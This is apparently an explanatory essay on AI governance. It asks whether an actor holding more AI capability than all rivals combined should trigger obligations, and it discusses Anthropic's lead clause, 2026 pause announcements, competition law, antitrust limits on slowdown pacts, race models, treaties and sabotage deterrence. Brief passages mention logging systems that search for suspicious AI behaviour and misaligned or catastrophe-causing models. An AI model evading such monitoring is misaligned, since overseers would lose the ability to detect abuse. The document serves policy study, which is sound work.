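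That is a sensible reason for a policy about runaway progress, but such a policy could miss a growing lead. If Alder's rivals have no such AI researchers and slow to threefold growth, Alder's advantage over each of them triples every year. If Alder started level with five rivals, it would have more capability than all of them combined after about 18 months, without meeting the July test for acceleration.

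### What Anthropic promises at the threshold

Anthropic separates what it plans to do at the threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI. Anthropic would also publish reports on the risks and have at least one outside expert review them.

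The recommendations for the industry go further. A developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe with its models, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. The argument should cover malicious insiders with the highest level of access. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". An executive would have to get past those controls to give the company's AI a secret loyalty.

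Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations alone. Earlier versions of the policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models.

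Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments related to competitors, so Anthropic's obligations now depend partly on what its rivals do.

### "Anthropic in the lead"

The first of these commitments, headed "Anthropic in the lead", has the same wording in the April and July versions. It applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated-research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

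If both conditions hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment until it can make that argument, but it no longer has to delay if it stops believing that it has "a significant lead".

Anthropic makes a similar promise for the opposite case, in which every competitor at this level is careful, but it makes none for the case where a careless rival is close behind.

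| Situation once Anthropic has a highly capable model | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed to match or exceed their precautions |
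| A competitor has one, or soon will, without strong precautions | No commitment to delay |

In the third case, the company says it would still "strongly consider" a pause.

The reasoning behind the lead clause is almost the reverse of the argument for the combined threshold. Anthropic sees a lead as spare time the leader can use to work on safety without a less careful developer overtaking it. The argument for the combined threshold is that a large enough lead is dangerous in itself, even if the leader's AI is perfectly safe.

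Suppose Alder adopts the same clause and needs four months to show that its new model is safe. If its nearest rival is a year behind, Alder can wait four months and still be eight months ahead. Having kept its promise, it is then free to extend its lead until it has more AI capability than everyone else combined. If the nearest rival is only three months behind, Alder's lead runs out before it finishes the work, and it may then continue without a convincing safety argument.

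The required safety argument might limit some abuses of power, because it has to cover insiders, including the chief executive. It would do less to limit abuses by the company as a whole, because the proposed controls stop people from evading the company's rules for using its AI, and the company can change those rules.

The duty in this clause is also much easier to end than to trigger. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors before the duty begins, but the duty ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant", and it makes both judgements itself. It admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies.

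The clause is less likely to take effect the better rivals are at keeping secrets. OpenAI and Google don't tell Anthropic what their unreleased models can do, so Anthropic might lack clear evidence of a lead even if it were far ahead. Requiring clear evidence protects Anthropic from pausing by mistake and being overtaken, but it is worse for everyone else because it lets a leader continue when the size of its lead is uncertain.

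Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the clause. The company's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether its assessment of the risks is adequate. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. But the company must publish each change, and staff can report breaches anonymously, so it would be hard to drop the clause quietly.

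### Did the clause apply in November 2026?

Anthropic used the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing to announce that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus. In the first, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. In the second, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met.

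Anthropic based this statement on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. In that assessment, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going.

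The call had already been close in July. METR found it plausible that that month's models had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner. METR also agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

An acceleration appears in test scores only after the research behind it is over, so forecasts can give earlier warning. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

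The finding could satisfy the first condition of the lead clause if the models Anthropic expected were imminent. The second condition requires clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point, which Anthropic could hardly have had, judging by public information. Within a week of the filing, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Anthropic's best released model on Epoch AI's index, and by the end of the month Google DeepMind's chief was also crediting AI with some of his company's progress. Anthropic may have known more about its own unreleased models, but it would also have needed to know about its competitors'.

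In the passages that Zinner quotes, Anthropic says only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. It doesn't say whether it considered itself in the lead. So the main consequences were steps it had already planned, such as more logging and security research, and the clause that might have forced it to stop probably did not apply.

### The pauses Anthropic did announce

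On 30 November, Anthropic announced two short delays anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's new measures as voluntary first steps towards the laws he wants. He did not base his case for them on the lead clause.

The first is a six-week delay to its next frontier model, which Amodei said he could extend if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the model's release. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) describes it as a delay to pretraining, during which other research continues. The difference matters for a lead because a company that postpones only the release can still use the model internally, while postponing training gives rivals time to catch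 up.

Even on the second reading, the effect may be small. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate.

The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use the model for research on improving future models. The waiting period is an experiment, and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei would like the law to require.

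The waiting period is one of the few adopted rules that depend on an actor's position. If "the frontier" means the best AI that anyone has, a company pulling ahead would have to wait every time, while one catching up would never have to. But the rule compares each new model with the best existing system, not with rivals' combined capability.

Fourteen days would do little to narrow a lead. If Alder lost two full weeks of progress while its rivals carried on, its advantage over each of them would shrink by about 7% at sixfold annual growth and 22% at 625-fold growth. The actual loss would be smaller because Alder's older models could keep working. Lifland predicts that following the rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much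 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the inadequacy of the offer left him nearly speechless.

Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to pull its competitors towards better safety practices, for example because they lose job candidates to it, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

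Lifland mainly disagrees about how much time safety requires. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, a promise to be careful while ahead can't be enough, because the lead will run out long before the safety work is done. A leader could gain more time only by widening its lead, which would bring it closer to the combined threshold.

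### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter covers the case where another project is ahead. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for safety. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building it first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

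OpenAI's promise depends partly on who is ahead and partly on an absolute measure, the distance to human-level AI. It also depends on OpenAI's opinion of the rival, which gives OpenAI wide discretion to decide that the leading project doesn't share its values.

A company that kept such a promise could push the leader over the combined threshold. If Cedar stopped competing and made its 35 units of AI labour available to Alder, which has 80, the effect would be the same as if their government had merged them. The race would be less intense, and Alder might have more time for safety, but a single project would control almost two thirds of the world's AI labour.

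In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". That promise can conflict with helping a rival that is close to success, and OpenAI didn't explain how it would weigh the two. It published newer principles in April 2026, so the Charter may no longer be the best guide to what it would do.

The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are defined relative to human ability, not to rivals' AI. They can still affect a lead because the leader reaches each limit first. If Alder is three months ahead and takes three months to show that its safeguards are adequate, its rivals catch up while it waits. But if Alder has its safeguards ready and its rivals then spend six months on theirs, the same limit lengthens Alder's lead.

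### Why most thresholds are absolute

Most companies' safety policies focus on what a single system can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Their shared elements include capability thresholds like Anthropic's.

This makes sense for the dangers these policies address. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not its developer is in the lead. A company can also test its own model, but it can only guess what its competitors' secret models can do.

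Company policies that mention rivals often do so to allow weaker precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This provision applies when a competitor has moved ahead, so it is the reverse of a rule triggered by a company's own lead.

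The main AI laws use the number of operations in a model's training as their threshold.

| Law | Training threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The European Commission can designate other models, using criteria such as their number of users |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
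| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million, after amendments that brought it close to California's law |

Fixed compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because they are predictable. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Under a relative threshold, Alder could become subject to new duties overnight because its rival Cedar went bankrupt. Alder would also need information about its rivals to know whether it was complying.

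The European law does take other developers' models into account, because its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this group, and the developer can contest it. But a company that is a year ahead of everyone has the same duties as one that has just caught up. Both must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

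California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal something about a company that keeps its best AI to itself. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company could gradually make a government dependent on its software without causing any such incident.

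Thresholds based on training can also miss the leader. If California counts operations the way Anthropic's Jared Kaplan did, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below its threshold, although Anthropic itself is covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold. As computing power gets cheaper, the European threshold will cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier.

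The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 covers how the companies run themselves and doesn't address either kind of threshold. The internal controls mentioned in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) might make it harder for an executive to misuse a company's AI, however large that company's lead is.

### Half of a market

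Competition authorities have dealt with companies far ahead of their rivals for decades. In EU law, a firm is dominant when it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. This definition is close to the second premise of the argument for a trigger, that a leader could override everyone else.

The 50% figure comes from a case involving AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company. AKZO was a leading maker of organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to produce plastics and, in Britain at the time, to bleach flour. When ECS, a small British firm, expanded from the flour business into plastics, AKZO threatened it and then offered its flour customers unreasonably low prices. The European Commission fined AKZO in 1985, noting that AKZO's market share was as large as those of all the remaining producers combined.

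In 1991 the European Court of Justice upheld most of the decision. It had already ruled that a very large market share is in itself evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances, and it now ruled that 50% was large enough. A firm with more than 50% of the market sells more than all its rivals together, so it passes the combined threshold when measured by sales.

Half is a convention in competition law too. Germany presumes a firm is dominant at a 40% market share. The European Commission's 2009 guidance said dominance was unlikely below 40%, yet the Commission had already found British Airways dominant with a share just under that. In the United States, Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1945 that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. These different thresholds reflect the problem discussed earlier, that a leader's power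 over its rivals does not change suddenly at half.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow is the presumption. A regulator who finds a share above half can presume that the firm is able to ignore its rivals unless the firm proves otherwise, perhaps by showing that new competitors could easily enter the market. For AI, this would place the burden of proof on the actor that holds most of the evidence. Anthropic's lead clause does the opposite, since it applies only once the company has clear evidence that it is ahead.

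EU competition law also allows a firm to be dominant but not to abuse its dominance. A dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to damage the competition that remains, and practices that are lawful for other firms can be illegal for it. An AI leader could likewise face extra duties without having to give up its lead. Under this approach, having more AI capability than all others combined would not in itself count as wrongdoing.

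Merger control goes further, because authorities can block a merger before it creates a dominant firm. A regulator could object to Alder buying Cedar, but would find it much harder to object if Alder reached the same size through its own research.

Other parts carry over badly, such as judging dominance by market share. Sales are recorded, but an actor's AI capability is hard to observe, and the two can differ widely. The more of its best AI an actor withholds from sale, the less dominant it looks. Suppose Alder has 120 units of AI labour and its rivals have 100 combined. If Alder sells only 30 units and its rivals sell everything, Alder's market share is 23%, although it has 55% of the capability.

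Before measuring market share, a court also decides which products compete with one another, so a firm can dominate organic peroxides without dominating chemicals. Separate markets might suit AI, where one company can be well ahead in hacking and behind in mathematics. But the combined threshold concerns a general workforce that its owner can move between fields, so a narrow market definition could make the leader look weaker than it is.

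Courts also consider how long a firm has held its share, and AKZO's had been stable for years. By that standard nobody dominates AI now, because a new model takes the lead on Epoch AI's index every few weeks. Giving weight to stability is reasonable when a mistaken finding of dominance would punish a successful company and a late one would cost customers some money. It is much less reasonable if a leader could use a few months' advantage to make its position permanent.

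Enforcement is also slow. ECS complained in 1982, and the court ruled nine years later. The EU found such cases too slow for digital markets, so it passed a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. A company is presumed to be covered if it provides a major online service such as a search engine or app store, has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and exceeds a set turnover or market value. When it wanted to act sooner, the EU chose these absolute thresholds over the relative one of 50% it already had, so regulators don't have to calculate a company's market share.

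Finally, competition law applies to businesses. A court could order Alder to supply its rivals, but it has no such power over Birch, whose AI belongs to a state and is used by its army. If Alder's own government took control of the company for military purposes, competition law could stop applying to it just as its lead became more dangerous.

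## Is it safer to prevent such a lead, share it or bind the leader?

Governments have three broad ways to deal with a lead over all others combined. They could stop any actor from getting that far ahead, make the leader share its AI, or let it lead and restrict what it may do.

All three options involve a trade-off. When rivals are close together, each has less time to make its AI safe before another overtakes it. An actor with a comfortable lead has more time, but also more power over everyone else.

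### The danger of a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the first half of this trade-off as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the care the team took, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster.

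A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins safely, while if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by d. If the leader takes care s, the second team can win by taking slightly less than s − d. It gains from doing so if s − d is more than (1 − e)s, the value it puts on losing to a leader that careful. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if

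leader's care ≤ d / e

With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, the leader can raise its level of care to only 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce that chance to 50%.

Extra teams make a safe outcome less likely because the best two are then usually closer in skill. If skill is random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With enmity at 1, the average chance of a safe outcome falls from 33% to 17%.

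Surprisingly, disaster in the model also tends to become more likely as teams learn more about one another's skill. An assessor who published how close the rivals were might therefore make the race more dangerous, even though outsiders need that information to spot a dangerous lead.

The model assumes that taking more care always slows a team down and that the first success decides the whole outcome, so its percentages are only illustrative. But it suggests a way to ease the trade-off. Enmity is high when a team expects the winner to dominate it. If the winner had to share its AI, or could not use it against the losers, enmity would fall, and every team could take more care even if no team had a longer lead.

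### How much power a safe lead brings

The earlier lead-time formula gives a rough idea of the other half of the trade-off. The table shows the leader's share of all AI labour if it has five equal rivals and the same computing power as each of them.

| Lead | Sixfold growth a year | 36-fold | 625-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 months | 33% | 55% | 83% |
| 12 months | 55% | 88% | 99% |

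If safety work takes six months, a leader with just enough time to do it holds a third of the world's AI labour when growth is sixfold, but 83% when growth is 625-fold. Faster progress therefore makes a lead of the same length much more dangerous if the leader is untrustworthy.

A leader that stops to work on safety lets its rivals catch up, so its share of AI capability falls again. The case for a comfortable lead therefore depends on whether others can trust the leader to give up its advantage in this way, since it could promise to stop and then carry on, keeping its power.

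### The case for a trusted leader

Some people think a careful company or a democracy should be well ahead in AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. It calls Anthropic's approach a middle way. The company tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others will compete with it on safety.

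In his November sequel, Amodei adds that when many actors can build powerful AI, the risks depend a lot on how carefully each one trains its models and whether it will hold one back when something looks wrong, so if one of them is going to lead, it matters which.

Similar reasoning applies to countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists racing ahead while slowing opponents among the strategies that other writers favour. Courts, journalists and voters constrain an elected government much more than they constrain a dictator. A democracy that gave up its lead could not make an autocracy do the same.

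This is a good argument for preferring one leader to another, but a weaker one for letting any leader grow without limit. A bigger democratic lead makes an autocracy less likely to overtake the democracies, but it may make it easier for an elected head of government to take power with a leading company's help. These are Torges's two largest routes to extreme concentration.

Trusting the leading actor also means trusting whoever runs it later. Voters can elect a different president and a board can replace a chief executive, and their successors would inherit the AI. A company's good behaviour while it has close competitors is also limited evidence of how it would behave without any.

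Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, and he wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Amodei's sincerity doesn't answer this objection, because a sincere leader may still misjudge the risks or be too confident in its own restraint.

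### Keeping rivals level

The most direct way to prevent a dominant lead is to keep several actors at the same level. Cotra considered this but turned to other ideas, because a tighter race leaves less slack for safety work and parity would be hard to engineer precisely. A regulator could give computing power to trailing companies or make the leader wait, but it would be working from old information, which is a bigger problem the faster AI improves.

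Slowing everyone down would give them all more time, but the effect on the leader's advantage depends on how the slowdown starts. Kokotajlo illustrates this with two cars driving three seconds apart. If both drivers drop to the same lower speed at the same moment, the distance between them stays the same, and the second car takes longer to cover it. If each driver slows down on reaching the same speed-limit sign, the distance shrinks.

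A slowdown in AI development reduces the leader's advantage if each actor slows on reaching a set level of capability, but not if all slow on the same date. Suppose Alder is three months ahead and AI labour is growing 625-fold a year, so Alder has five times as much as each rival. If everyone slows to 25-fold growth on the same day, Alder still has five times as much, and its lead grows to six months. If each actor slows only when its AI reaches the set level, the rivals' AI labour keeps growing at the faster rate for three months after Alder slows. Alder then has only 2.2 times as much as each of them.

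### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

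An agreement between the companies would be quicker to arrange, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering any justification (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example, and a pause is an agreement not to develop or release products.

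A court may not accept safety as a defence even if it does weigh the benefits. An American engineers' association once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and other poor work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

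Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but the companies are unlikely to all stop. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

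The dispute became public in September. Amodei called for a slowdown and said companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The following day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

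On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. They do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

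Officials were suspicious for a different reason. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted protection from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

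Their suspicion matters for the combined threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used nearly three quarters of the five leading developers' computing power at the end of 2025. If they coordinated closely enough to count as one actor, an agreement meant to prevent one kind of dangerous lead could create another. Rules that kept out new competitors would then make that lead last.

Guidance from the authorities may be an alternative to a formal antitrust exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed such an exemption. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted guidance, for example through letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One panellist thought that the authorities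 should not weigh safety against competition, because people could then ask for the same treatment for many other social goals.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing antitrust law already gives companies more room to coordinate on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that Congress create safe harbours for safety work, perhaps modelled on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

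Felstead thinks the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem is a law that orders developers to stop at certain capability levels, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely in the near term. A law that slowed only the leader would avoid the problem too, because the leader would not need an agreement with its rivals.

### Halting development by treaty

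Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the race. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. The ban would start at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

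Coalition governments would first find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would gather the chips in monitored facilities and check that no one was using them for forbidden training. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. The coalition could sanction countries that refused to take part and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

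The treaty would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Advocates of a halt mainly fear misaligned AI, but a halt would also limit dangerous leads if it began before AI could automate AI research, as they want. Anthropic's November finding about its own research suggests that it may be too late to start one that early.

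A halt also makes cheating more valuable. Suppose everyone obeys except one secret project with 2% of the world's AI labour. If its labour grows sixfold a year while everyone else's stays the same, it will have more than all others combined in a little over two years. In an open race, a project that far behind would have little chance of dominating anyone.

The treaty's defenders can reply that frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies make. Two years also gives inspectors a reasonable chance of finding the chips. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project needs, and Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

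They also accept that people would miss out on useful AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the current path does. A council that controls the world's AI chips would be very powerful, even if it never trained a model. As long as the council's members distrust one another, each has a reason to watch how the others use that power. If the members stopped being rivals, the treaty could lead to a bad world government.

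### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might enforce a limit without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state has less reason to make an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI because it expects rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and go as far as physically destroying data centres.

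Under MAIM, rivals in effect enforce a threshold. They would act against a bid for what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. That is closer to a decisive strategic advantage than to having more AI capability than all others combined. But rivals would have to act well before the leader reached it, because an actor with much better AI could also defend its data centres much better.

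The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the deterrence between nuclear powers. But unlike a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, an AI project on its way to dominance may look like any other large data centre. Each rival would have to decide for itself when the danger was great enough to act.

Suppose Birch's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2, as in the earlier example, and Birch attacks once it can no longer rule out that Alder has half of all AI labour. Birch would then attack when its estimate reached 33%, although Alder's true share could be as low as 20%. It might therefore start a war over a lead that threatened nobody.

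This is more likely when a state can sabotage its rival with little loss to itself. If Birch values avoiding domination at 100 and expects to lose 20 from Alder's retaliation, an attack that is sure to work is worthwhile once Birch sees a 20% chance that Alder is about to dominate. If Birch would lose only 2 by launching a covert cyberattack, a 2% chance is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM works because sabotage is relatively easy, but that ease also means states may act on weak evidence.

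Alder might respond by hiding its progress, which would make Birch's estimate even less reliable. A rival that thinks it will soon be unable to stop the leader also has a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States never did so, which shows that fear of a rival's rise does not always lead to an attack.

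Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM needs careful maintenance, so they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let one another see what happens inside them. A spoiled training run is much easier to recover from than a nuclear strike, so states could begin with mild sabotage and wait for a response. These measures would reduce the danger of a mistake, but letting rivals look closely at a state's data centres would also show them what to attack.

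Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a way for states to deter one another, and it also does little about concentration within a country. Cedar can't legally sabotage Alder, and a foreign attack would be a poor way to stop Alder's chief executive from taking over their own country's government.

### Sharing the leader's AI

Governments could give everyone else access to the leader's AI instead of holding the leader back. Cotra proposes that a company should have to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. The company could then no longer keep a much better AI workforce to itself, and its customers could use the same AI to defend themselves.

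The rule would need more detail to work. If Alder kept 119 of its 120 units of AI labour and sold one at a very high price, its model would technically be on sale. Regulators would have to set a minimum quantity, limit the price, or both. They would also have to decide when two models count as the same, as with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2.

Misuse is a serious problem for Cotra's rule. Under it, Anthropic would have had to choose in April 2026 between selling Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, including hackers, and not using it internally. Suppose one person in ten million would use AI to attempt mass murder. A thousand vetted users would almost certainly include no such person, but a billion users would include about 100.

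A company could meet the rule by delaying its own use of a model until the model was safe to sell. It would have a strong incentive to develop safeguards quickly, and it would lose the head start from using the model in secret. But its researchers would have to work with older AI in the meantime, so a rival not bound by the rule could overtake it.

Giving public bodies wider access carries less risk of misuse than selling to everyone. A government could require Alder to give courts, legislators and safety inspectors the same AI that it gives the army or its own executives. This would help them spot abuses and prevent the head of government from having better advice than everyone meant to check them. It would not help Birch, which would still face a foreign leader with superior AI.

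A joint international project could include Birch. The project's members would not need to race one another, and each could have a say in how the project used its AI. However, if the project combined all four actors, whoever gained control of it would control all of the invented world's AI labour, and no actor would be left outside to resist.

The members could guard against one of them trying to take over by keeping the project's chips in several countries and giving each member a copy of every model. If one member tried, the others could leave with working AI. But the copies would also give thieves more places to steal from and make it easier for a member to leave for bad reasons.

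### Naam's case for plural AI

The technologist Ramez Naam goes further and wants powerful AI to be as widely available as possible. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentration of power the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with his family's stories of a government that routinely lied to its people.

Naam argues that people who run websites and other systems need good AI to protect those systems. He considers several competing companies with closed models much safer than one laboratory, and thinks open-weight models reduce the risk of monopoly further. He doesn't expect AI to become a natural monopoly like an operating system, because customers can switch between language models very easily. He would also like developers to use other developers' AIs to check their own.

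That last idea partly addresses the fear that a world with many AIs would have no oversight, though AIs trained in similar ways could still have the same faults.

The obvious objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them, whereas a company can stop serving a dangerous customer. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the weights of the most advanced models secret so that terrorists can't use them to make biological weapons. Naam replies that every technology has caused some damage, and that tight control of AI increases the risk of totalitarianism. He says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

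The disagreement is largely about how bad the worst misuse could be. If AI mostly helps criminals steal money, wide access looks attractive, because many well-equipped defenders can limit the damage. If AI could enable one person to start a pandemic, even 100 users in a billion who wanted to do so would be too many. The speed of progress matters too. Open models three months behind the frontier are a useful check on the leader at sixfold annual growth, but at 625-fold growth they would be far less capable than the leader's best system.

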